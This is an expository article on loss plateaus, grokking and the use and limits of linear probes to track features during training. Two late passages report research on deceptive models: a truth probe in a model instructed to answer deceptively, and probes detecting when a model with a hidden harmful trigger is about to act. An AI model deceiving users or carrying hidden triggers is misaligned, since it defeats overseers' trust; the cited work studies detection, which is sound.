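# Internal features that form during loss plateaus before sudden performance gains in neural networks

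## Flat loss, sudden improvement, and what can change in between

When a neural network trains, a number called the loss measures how wrong its answers are. The loss usually falls fairly steadily, but sometimes it stays almost constant for a long time, which is called a loss plateau, and then quickly drops to near its final value. In a related pattern, some networks get their training examples right early but only start to answer new examples correctly much later. In both cases, the network seems from the curve to change little before it suddenly improves.

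In many experiments, the network's internal values change steadily while the loss stays flat, and some of them already encode intermediate results of the eventual solution. Researchers study which changes occur, how to detect them, and why they barely affect the loss.

### Training and the numbers it produces

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer of the network takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result on. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and the activations at one layer for a given input are the network's representation of that input. The last layer, called the readout, turns the final representation into a score for each possible answer. A standard formula then converts the scores into probabilities.

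Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. At each step, the training program runs a batch of examples through the network and computes the loss and its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest. It then moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A run may take hundreds of steps or a million, and researchers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during the run to examine later.

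For problems with a fixed list of answers, the usual loss is cross-entropy. Each example contributes −ln q, where q is the probability the network gives the correct answer, and the loss is the average over examples. An example contributes about 0.105 when q = 0.9 and zero when q = 1. Guessing between two equally likely answers gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693, and guessing among p equally likely answers gives ln p, which is about 4.57 for p = 97. If the loss on a two-answer task is stuck at 0.693, the network's output is no better than a coin toss. A plateau somewhat below the guessing value often means that the network has solved an easy part of the task.

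Most of the experiments use transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols) and keeps a vector of activations for each position, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write a layer as two additions to this stream, leaving out some rescaling:

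$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The first term, attention, moves information between positions. For each position, it computes weights over the positions it may read from, usually the current and earlier ones, and adds a weighted mixture of their contents. The second, the MLP, is a small network that processes each position separately. Because both parts add to the stream, a result that an early layer writes there stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Researchers can also read that result from the activations.

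### Two kinds of plateau

Two situations go by similar names and produce similar-looking graphs, and it is easy to confuse them.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer on a moving-window sum. The input is a sequence of 16 numbers. The first output copies the first number, and each later output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). Training was single-pass, meaning that each step used fresh examples, in this case 256 new sequences. The network therefore had no fixed training set to memorise, and its training and test losses were nearly identical. The loss stayed high and then dropped rapidly, a pattern called abrupt learning. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, had earlier found the same pattern when a transformer learned to fill in missing entries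 of a matrix. The drop came with no change in the training procedure or its settings.

The other situation is grokking, a term introduced by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) in *Grokking*, a paper from OpenAI. They trained small transformers on part of a table of equations, such as division modulo 97, and held out the rest as a test. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no hint of its size or order, so filling in the missing entries was much like solving a Sudoku. In the best-known run, the training set was half of the table, a few thousand equations. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out equations improved very little until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to reach the same level.

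Here, the network has already fitted the training set and held-out accuracy stays flat, but the held-out loss in that run rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it fell. The network became more confident in its wrong answers to equations outside its training set, then began to answer them correctly.

Power and colleagues found the effect most clearly when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within the allotted time. With more data, the training and held-out curves ran closer together. On one task, combining permutations of five objects, removing another 1% of the data when the training set was already near the minimum size lengthened the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%. Weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed compared with most other changes they tried. Grokking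 can occur without weight decay, though, since the million-step run used none. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) measures the delay by dividing the step at which held-out accuracy first passes a chosen threshold by the step at which training accuracy passes it. For the division run, this ratio is at least roughly 1,000 with a threshold close to perfect accuracy. The ratio can change with the threshold, so it means little unless the threshold is also given.

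This distinction limits what experiments on grokking can prove about single-pass training, and vice versa. An explanation of grokking can refer to a contest between memorising the training set and learning the rule, but that explanation doesn't apply to single-pass training, where performance starts out poor on both old and new examples. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explicitly contrast grokking with their own single-pass experiments, in which they found intermediate steps of algorithms ("quiet features") inside transformers before the loss fell.

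### How flat is flat?

A curve can look flat because of the scale of the graph, so the word needs a number behind it. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) takes a window of training steps and computes the relative variation of the training loss L within it:

$$v = \frac{\max L}{\min L} - 1$$

If the loss stays between 0.680 and 0.693, then v = 0.693/0.680 − 1 ≈ 0.019, a variation of about 2%. The paper calls a window with v ≤ 0.1 a 10% plateau. It computes v from the raw loss at every update because averaging can hide swings.

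Even 10% leaves room for some learning. On a two-answer task, the loss can fall from 0.693 to 0.630, which means the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. With 97 answers, a 10% fall from the guessing value raises that probability by half, from about 0.010 to 0.016. When the loss is near zero, even tiny changes can make v large. If training loss shrinks from 0.001 to 0.0001, v is 9, although the change is invisible on an ordinary graph. The training loss in a typical grokking plot, which stays close to zero, may therefore be far from flat by this measure.

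Other studies define a plateau by a particular loss level. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026), a study of an alternative way of sending error signals through a network, requires the smoothed loss to stay within 3% of the loss of a constant prediction for at least 50 steps. The plateau ends when the loss drops below 90% of that value. This rule identifies networks that have made almost no progress at the output, so it would miss a plateau at a partial solution, which v would detect.

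The two kinds of plateau can also overlap. A network has fitted its training set once it scores the correct answer highest on every training example, even by a tiny margin. Suppose there are 97 possible answers, and on every example the network gives the correct one probability 0.0110 and each of the others about 0.0103. Its training accuracy is 100%, but its loss is 4.51, barely below the 4.57 of uniform guessing. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* points out that a fitted network can have any training loss between zero and ln p, where p is the number of possible answers. The paper uses this to study a delayed rise in held-out accuracy while the training loss is flat in the strict sense.

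### What a loss value leaves open

Very different networks can have the same loss, because the loss is a single number that depends on many weights. The transformers in the original grokking experiments had about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the input symbols.

The simplest case is two networks with different weights that compute exactly the same function. For example, swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with all their connections, leaves every output the same. Activations can also differ without affecting the output. If the final representation has two numbers and the readout gives the second zero weight, that number could be noise or the correct carry bit of an addition, and the outputs and loss would be identical. A researcher could still recover the carry bit with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen activations, but this would not show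 that the network uses the bit.

Networks can also give the same answers on the training set but different answers on other inputs. Zhao gives an example with addition modulo 5, where the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table that stores these three answers has zero training loss, and so does a network that has learned to add. Only the one that has learned to add can be relied on for 2 + 4 = 1. A training loss near zero therefore doesn't show which solution a network has learned, and the network may drift from one towards the other while its loss stays near zero.

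Gradient descent can also move the weights a long way while the loss barely changes. For small steps, the distance the weights move is proportional to the length of the gradient, while the drop in loss is proportional to its square. For example, if the gradient has length 0.01 and keeps pointing the same way, each step of size 0.1 moves the weights by 0.001 and lowers the loss by 0.00001. After 1,000 steps the weights have moved a distance of 1, which can be a large change in a small network, but a loss that started at 0.693 has only fallen to 0.683. That 1.5% change is easily small enough to count as a plateau. Adam, the optimiser in many of these experiments, rescales its steps so that the weights can keep moving quickly even when the gradient is tiny.

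Weights can change during a plateau without getting any closer to a solution, so it takes measurements to tell whether the network is making progress. Recent work reports progress in both settings. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) concludes that, in single-pass-style training on the full data distribution, loss alone can miss substantial progress in a representation. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) finds that representation learning before grokking is "slow but not absent".

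### Is the jump an artefact of the metric?

A sceptic could object that the sudden improvement is an illusion, an argument that comes from a debate about large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many such jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric.

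Schaeffer and colleagues argue that an all-or-nothing metric can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has L tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently. If the grader gives credit only when the whole answer is correct, the expected score is roughly $p^L$. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the score from 3% to 17%, and raising it again to 0.9 lifts the score to 59%. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's answers to arithmetic problems by the number of wrong tokens, the sharp jumps became smooth slopes. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grading. They did not claim that language models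 cannot have emergent abilities.

Their paper compares models of different sizes, whereas a plateau occurs during the training of a single network, but the same algebra applies. Zhao describes a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while its accuracy stays at zero, because some wrong answer remains slightly more probable. Its cross-entropy would fall from 4.6 to 0.8 over the same period, so a plot of accuracy alone would show a plateau that does not exist in the loss.

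The objection that sudden gains are produced by the choice of metric fails in many of the cases studied here, because the loss itself is flat and then drops. Cross-entropy is continuous, as the objection recommends, and it falls with every small gain in the probability of the correct answer, which is why Naidu and colleagues used it. Of their ten algorithmic tasks, six showed a clear two-phase pattern in held-out loss as the training budget grew, and similar patterns appeared within single training runs. On four of the six, including binary addition, the loss was roughly constant and then fell almost to zero. The loss on the moving-window sum follows the same pattern.

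The objection still has some force for the other two of the six tasks, multiplication and breadth-first search (a method of exploring a graph). Their loss declined gradually and then more steeply, and such a bend in the curve is a weaker phenomenon than a plateau. The reply also doesn't cover grokking results reported only as accuracy, and researchers usually define grokking by held-out accuracy. In the original division run, the simple form of the objection fails, because held-out loss was getting worse during most of the flat stretch, so accuracy was not hiding a smooth improvement in loss. But the recovery looks more sudden because Power and colleagues plotted it on a logarithmic time axis, where the stretch from 100,000 to a million steps takes up no more room than the stretch from 100 to 1,000. On an ordinary axis, the climb to near-perfect accuracy would fill most of the graph.

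The evidence for language models is mixed. Barez and colleagues accept that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but point to others that appear in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples. Averaging can also hide jumps. A language model's loss averages over a huge number of separate skills, so it can fall smoothly even if the model learns each skill abruptly but at a different time.

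## What a linear probe measures and what it cannot show

Much of the evidence about what changes inside a network during a plateau comes from linear probes. A property is decodable if a probe predicts it correctly on new inputs. Properties can be decodable in an untrained network, or in a trained network that never uses them, so decodability alone does not show that a network has learned a property or uses it.

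### The procedure

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network. At layer k, with activations $h_k$, the probe is

$$f_k(h_k) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where W and b belong to the probe and softmax turns scores into probabilities. They likened probes to thermometers, because the measurement leaves the network as it was: no gradient from the probe reaches the network's weights. Their probes predicted the network's own target labels. At the last layer, such a probe amounts to a refit of the readout, which can run ahead of the network's own accuracy or trail it. Any other property of the input can also serve as the target.

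To follow a feature through training, a researcher repeats the measurement at many checkpoints:

1. Load the network as it was at training step t and freeze its weights.
2. Run a set of inputs through it and record the activation vector h at one layer and one position.
3. Work out the true value z of the feature for each input.
4. Fit a probe that predicts z from h on some of the inputs.
5. Score the probe on the remaining inputs.
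6. Do the same for the other layers, positions and checkpoints, with a new probe each time.

For a feature that is either 0 or 1, the usual probe is logistic regression. It gives z = 1 the probability

$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

and the fitting program chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy plus a penalty:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[-z_i \ln q_i - (1-z_i)\ln(1-q_i)\bigr] + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

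The penalty λ (regularisation) discourages large weights. For a numerical feature, the probe is a linear regression, and its score is $R^2 = 1 - \sum(z_i-\hat z_i)^2/\sum(z_i-\bar z)^2$. This is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the mean. Both fits are convex problems, so every local minimum is a global minimum.

The unseen inputs in step 5 are essential because a linear probe on d activations can fit any yes/no labels on d + 1 or fewer inputs, unless the inputs line up in an unusual way. With 512 activations and 500 training inputs, perfect training accuracy is practically guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the activations encode the feature. Accuracy should also be compared with that of a probe that ignores its input. The carry from adding two random bits is 1 only a quarter of the time, so a probe that always outputs 0 is right 75% of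 the time. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, is 50% for this probe.

Each checkpoint needs its own probe because training can rotate the direction that represents a feature. Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained on one checkpoint performs worse on another. A fixed probe could therefore miss a feature that the network still has.

The choice of token position can also greatly affect a probe's accuracy. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) used probes to predict which of four directions a language model would choose as it reasoned its way around a grid. In one model, a linear probe reached 80% balanced accuracy at positions selected for their likely relevance, compared with 66% at random positions. The choice of middle layer made little difference.

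### Decodability without learning

Alain and Bengio found that probes performed better on deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% near the output. A layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it, so the layers must have rearranged the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. A linear probe's accuracy therefore depends on how a layer encodes information as well as whether the information is there, and random weights can change the encoding too.

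For example, take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each −1 or +1, and let the feature be whether they are equal. A linear probe on the raw inputs computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$ and predicts "equal" if the result is positive. To be right on (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it needs both $w_1 + w_2 + b > 0$ and $-w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$. Adding these gives $b > 0$. To be right on the two unequal pairs, it needs $w_1 - w_2 + b \le 0$ and $-w_1 + w_2 + b \le 0$, which add to give $b \le 0$, so no linear probe can be right on all four.

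Now pass the inputs through two units with the common relu function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{relu}(-x_1-x_2) = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } x_1 = x_2\\ 0 & \text{if } x_1 \neq x_2\end{cases}$$

A probe that adds the two units and compares the total with 1 is always right, even though the layer is untrained. The weights don't need to be this simple. With about twenty randomly weighted ReLU units, a linear probe can almost certainly separate the equal pairs from the unequal ones.

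Some steps of real algorithms are even easier for a probe to decode. The carry from adding bits a and b is 1 exactly when a + b > 1.5, which is a linear test, so a probe can recover the carry once a layer averages the two bits at one position.

The effect is large on real data. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio's probes misclassified 8% of test images when they used the input, but only 2% when they used the later layers of an untrained network. Researchers can correct for this by running the same probe at step 0, before any training, and counting only the rise above that score.

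Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, compared trained and random weights in ELMo, a language model that produces a vector for each word in its context. A probe for parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) reached 97.8% accuracy on the first layer above the word embeddings, which encode each word on its own. When the layers above the embeddings had random weights, the probe still reached 95.7%, so training those layers raised the probe's accuracy by only about two points.

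### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also work out the feature for itself from something else in the activations. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every distinct word in a vocabulary a random tag from the list of 45 parts of speech. A word kept its tag wherever it appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could only get them right by recognising words and memorising the list. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. Their results for ELMo's first layer were:

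| Probe | Parts of speech (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally good on the real labels, but the large one could have memorised most of its answers. Even the linear probe got 71% of the random tags right. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may make it easier to identify the word.

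Critics have questioned what random tags can show. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control with one fixed tag per word is not much like language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best solution is simply to memorise the tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that the activations contain nothing about the random tags. Its prompt-based method scored 74% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The second objection seems right in principle. A word determines its tag, so activations that preserve the word also preserve the tag, though extracting it takes work.

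A control is most useful when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would work when transplanted into another run. Early states worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state came. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which kept the effect of position but removed any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For a carry bit, a comparable control could assign a fixed random label to each pair of digits.

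### How much data and machinery the probe needs

Voita and Titov proposed to measure the effort behind a probe's accuracy as well as the accuracy itself. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. They agree on a type of probe and a way of training it. Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. For n examples with K possible labels, m of them in the first block, the total number of bits is

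$$L = m\log_2 K + \sum_{j=m+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $q_j$ is the probability that the probe in use at that point, trained only on earlier blocks, gives the correct label of example j. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing.

Sending 1,000 yes/no labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. Suppose a probe on one layer needs 100 examples before it gives every correct label a probability of 0.99. Sending the labels then takes 100 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 113 bits. If a probe on another layer needs 800 examples to reach the same quality, the total is about 803 bits. The two final probes are equally accurate, but the feature is much easier to extract from the first layer.

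In ELMo's first layer, Voita and Titov's probe reached 97.5% accuracy on parts of speech and 91.9% on random tags, a modest gap, but the code lengths were far apart, at 96 and 515 kilobits. At the embedding layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but their code was still much longer (302 kilobits against 173). Trained and random weights also differed more clearly in code length (192 and 294 kilobits) than in accuracy (97.8% and 95.7%). A second method, which directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights, gave similar results. *Pareto Probing* (2020) also argues that researchers should consider accuracy and complexity together because either one alone is easy to game.

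Code length would suit plateau experiments in which a probe already scores well on an untrained network. Accuracy then has little room to rise, but the number of examples the probe needs could still fall by a large factor, which would shorten the code. Code length doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

### When a linear probe misses a feature

Conversely, a low score does not show that a feature is absent. The raw inputs in the equality example determine the answer completely, yet no linear probe can recover it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black discs from white ones were only 62–75% accurate. When the labels were instead "mine" and "yours", relative to the player to move, accuracy reached 99% at a middle layer. A disc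 is black if "it is mine" and "black is to move" are both true or both false, so converting between the two sets of labels is the same equality problem.

Other features lie on curves. Lee and colleagues list language models that place the days of the week around a circle and represent numbers in two-digit addition as a spiral. Suppose a network stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ), with θ spread evenly between 0 and 2π. A linear regression that predicts θ itself can reach an R² of at most 6/π² ≈ 0.61, even though the point determines the angle exactly. A regression that predicts cos θ and sin θ would reach an R² of 1. A mediocre R² can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong quantity to predict.

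A nonlinear probe may find what a linear one misses, but it could also compute equality from the raw inputs by itself. No probe avoids both errors. Even if a linear probe does no better than chance, a later ReLU layer could still use the information. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) reasons that a model cannot be using information that a probe predicts no better than chance, which is too strong for a linear probe.

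### Why the date of arrival is uncertain

Research on plateaus often depends on when a feature appears, and the answer can change with the probe even if the network stays the same. Suppose the activations have 500 dimensions, each with random noise of standard deviation 1. The average activations for the two values of a feature slowly move apart, so that at step t each lies μ = t/1,000 from the midpoint between them. With unlimited data, the best linear probe has accuracy Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With n training examples, a simple probe that uses the difference between the two observed averages has an accuracy of roughly

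$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu^2}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + 500/n}}\right)$$

The second term under the root comes from noise in the estimated direction. The feature then "arrives" at these approximate steps:

| Accuracy threshold | Unlimited examples | 500 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 250 | 540 | 910 |
| 75% | 670 | 970 | 1,540 |
| 90% | 1,280 | 1,530 | 2,230 |

The first and last dates differ by a factor of nearly nine, although the feature strengthens at a constant rate and does not appear at any particular moment.

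Regularisation can also make a feature appear to form later than it did. If a feature changes the activations by only a small amount ε, the probe needs weights proportional to 1/ε, and the penalty grows in proportion to 1/ε². Under a strong penalty, a faint feature may look absent, then seem to form when the activations have only grown larger. Rescaling the activations before fitting the probe often helps. The measured date can also depend on the type of probe. At the best positions in Dimofte and colleagues' experiment, a linear probe scored 80% and a small nonlinear one 86%, so only the nonlinear probe would have detected the feature at a threshold of 85%.

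Most of these choices can make a feature seem to form later than it did. If a feature passes a strict test well before the loss falls, that is good evidence that it formed early. Evidence that a feature formed only when the loss fell is weaker, because a better probe might have found it sooner. This affects Naidu and colleagues' distinction between quiet and loud features, which depends on estimates of when features form.

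Voita and Titov mention work by Saphra and Lopez (2019) showing that probes are unsuitable for studying how a network learns. That warning seems fair if researchers use a probe to pick the single training step at which a feature appears. It applies less to a full curve of probe scores across training, if the probing procedure stays fixed and the curve includes a score at step 0 and a control at each checkpoint.

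### Decodable, robust and used

Three different claims can hide behind the statement that a network "represents" a feature. The feature may be decodable from ordinary inputs. The probe may also remain correct when someone changes the input in a way that changes the feature. Or the network may use the feature to produce its output. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, formalise these claims as weak decodability, strong decodability and steerability. Let φ be the probe, z(x) the true value of the feature and $\mathcal{L}$ a measure of error. Weak decodability means a low average error on new inputs of the same sort as the training inputs:

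$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\bigl(\varphi(h(x_k)),\, z(x_k)\bigr)$$

To test strong decodability, a researcher replaces each input $x_k$ with a changed input $T(x_k)$ and checks whether the probe, without retraining, predicts the new feature value $z(T(x_k))$. To test steerability, the researcher keeps the original input, edits the network's activations so that the probe outputs the new value, and checks whether the network behaves as it would on the changed input.

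Their experiment used π0.5, a model that controls a robot from images and written instructions. A probe on an early layer predicted the feature, the fraction of the task still to be done, with an R² of 0.95. But when the team replaced "put the pear onto the plate" with "put the apple onto the plate" and kept the images the same, the probe's output barely changed, so it was probably using only the images. The team then added such mismatched instructions to the training data and labelled them as no progress. A new probe at a deeper layer gave the intended outputs, but its R² on ordinary inputs dropped to 0.33. Because this probe had trained on instruction swaps, its success is weaker evidence than strong decodability requires.

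Steering along the first probe's direction failed. The edit disappeared by the next layer and did not move the robot's actions towards later stages of the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the feature is not steerable. The evidence seems to support a narrower conclusion, since they edited the early layer along the direction that had already shown no response to the instruction.

A probe trained to detect carries in addition may have learned only that large numbers often produce them. Changing 27 + 35 to 27 + 32 tests for this because it removes the carry from the units column but barely changes the size of the numbers. If the probe relied on size, its output would barely change.

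Networks can also preserve a feature that is irrelevant to their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer. A probe could still recover the tense of new sentences with 82% accuracy, the same as when the training data contained both tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word embeddings. When one kind of network started with random embeddings instead, accuracy fell from 84% to 60%, but it was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

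They then built an artificial task from strings of the letters a and b, in which the network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted a c into half of the strings at random. The c had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Smaller networks preserved less of this information. Evidently, a network can contain useless decodable features that don't come from inherited embeddings. This result is especially relevant to plateaus because many of the networks used to study them are also small, start from random weights and learn an artificial task.

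A probe may also succeed by using a feature that is correlated with the one it is meant to detect. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe for grammatical category may depend on the identity of the word, since many words nearly always belong to one category. To measure what each feature adds beyond the others, they predict the activations from a set of known features, rather than the reverse, then remove one feature at a time and see how much worse the prediction gets. In a speech model, their ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. It would be a common mistake to conclude from these scores that the speaker accounts for more of the activations, which they don't establish.

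### Erasing a feature

To find out whether a network uses a feature, researchers can remove it and see whether the output changes. For a linear probe, the smallest change that removes the probe's evidence moves the activation x to the nearest point x* where the probe is undecided, so that w·x* + b = 0. The shortest route runs along w, so x* = x − cw for some number c. Substituting this into the condition gives

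$$w\cdot x - c\lVert w\rVert^2 + b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

and therefore

$$x^* = x - \frac{w\cdot x + b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

For x = (3, 4), w = (3, 4) and b = −5, the probe's score is 20 and c = 20/25 = 0.8, so x* = (0.6, 0.8). The score at x* is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0. Steering uses the same edit with a target score other than 0. In activation patching, a related test, the researcher replaces the component along w with its value from a run on another input. The advantage is that the network really produces this value.

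Elazar and colleagues studied six properties in BERT, a language model that predicts words, and found no clear relation between how accurately a linear probe detected a property and how much erasing it harmed word prediction. To erase a property, they fitted a probe, removed its directions, and repeated this on what remained until no probe did meaningfully better than guessing the most common label. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing the 36 directions found for this property only changed word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 12%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it to 56%.

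These results came from sentences in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, erasing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Whether a feature is "unused" therefore depends on the task and the layer as well as the network.

### What can go wrong with erasure

Redundant copies of a feature can hide the effect of erasing it. Suppose two activations both equal the feature, but the probe uses only the first and the network uses only the second. Erasing the probe's direction then leaves the output unchanged, even though the network uses the feature. Barez and colleagues also warn about redundant representations and alternative pathways.

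The probe's direction may also contain other features. Let z and s be two independent features, each −1 or +1, and let the activations be (z + s, s). The probe w = (1, −1) recovers z perfectly by subtracting s. The erasure formula turns the activations into (s + z/2, s + z/2). The second activation, which contained only s, now also contains z, and this interferes with any later layer that relies on s. The erasure is also incomplete, because a new linear probe can still recover z with 75% accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) finds that this kind of mixing is hard to avoid. Even in a set-up that strongly favoured learning only the target concept, the probe put weight on other features.

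Erasing a direction can also lower performance by producing activations that never occur in normal operation, which later layers may handle poorly whatever the feature was. Researchers therefore compare the erasure with the removal of a random direction, but this is a weak control. The squared components of a random unit vector in d dimensions average 1/d, so removing that direction takes away on average 1/d of the activations' total variance. With 512 dimensions, this is about 0.2%. If the probe's direction holds 5% of the variance, erasing it removes about 26 times as much, and it could do more damage for that reason alone. A fairer control would remove a direction with similar variance, or the direction of an irrelevant feature that is just as decodable.

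The weakness of this control affects *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026), which studies medical questions that a language model usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from the errors, and none improved its accuracy. Erasing the associated direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while ten random erasures raised it by 0.3 points on average. Liu argues that the error signal is entangled with activity that the model needs. The steering results fit that view, but the comparison with random erasures adds little support, because erasing a random direction in this model's 4,096 dimensions removes only about 0.02% of the variance on average.

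In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in the language model Gemma-2-9B, which they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. A sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as combinations of learned directions, gave them 16,384 candidate features. They ranked these once by alignment with the probe and once by how strongly the model's preference for "True" over "False" depended on them. The top 100 features in each ranking had 12 in common, compared with 0.6 expected by chance.

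Removing 16 features that ranked highly for their effect on both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down. The probe-only set is a more useful control than the random set because its features also strongly affect a measurement, in this case the probe's output. Some of the difference between the probe-only set and the first set is expected, since the answer ranking already measured how sensitive the answer was to each feature. The result shows that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what drives the answer, but it doesn't mean that the probe's direction has no effect.

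Erasure is harder to interpret during a plateau because erasing a feature cannot make a network's answers much less accurate while they are still at chance, even if the feature will become important later. To learn whether an early feature matters later, researchers have to erase it at a later checkpoint or stop it from forming during training. Naidu and colleagues supplemented their probes with ablations.

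### The case for probes

Probes remain useful because they take little compute and let researchers answer a definite question. A researcher can test many layers, positions and checkpoints without changing the network, then save compute-heavy interventions for the most promising ones. Barez and colleagues recommend this use and also accept probes for comparing layers and detecting sensitive information.

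For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can decode the information. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), as described by Barez and colleagues, used linear probes to detect when a language model with a hidden harmful behaviour was about to show it. The probes scored above 99% at separating triggered from normal inputs, where chance is 50%. Liu's probes helped to decide when to withhold an answer, although they could not correct the medical errors. Bhardwaj and colleagues could detect when the robot had stalled from its progress signal, but could not use the signal to steer it.

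Experiments on plateaus have an advantage over many older probing studies because researchers can compare a network with earlier versions of itself, using the same architecture, inputs and probing procedure. If a feature's probe score rises well above its value at step 0, training has made that feature easier to extract, and neither the random initial layer nor the probe's flexibility can explain the rise by itself. Training might also have made all sorts of other information easier to extract, for example by enlarging the activations or mixing more positions together. A control feature whose score stays flat over the same checkpoints makes that explanation less likely. Together, the two curves are good evidence that the network was changing in a specific way during the plateau, but only an intervention can establish that the change contributed to the eventual solution.

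## Steps of an algorithm found inside transformers before the loss falls

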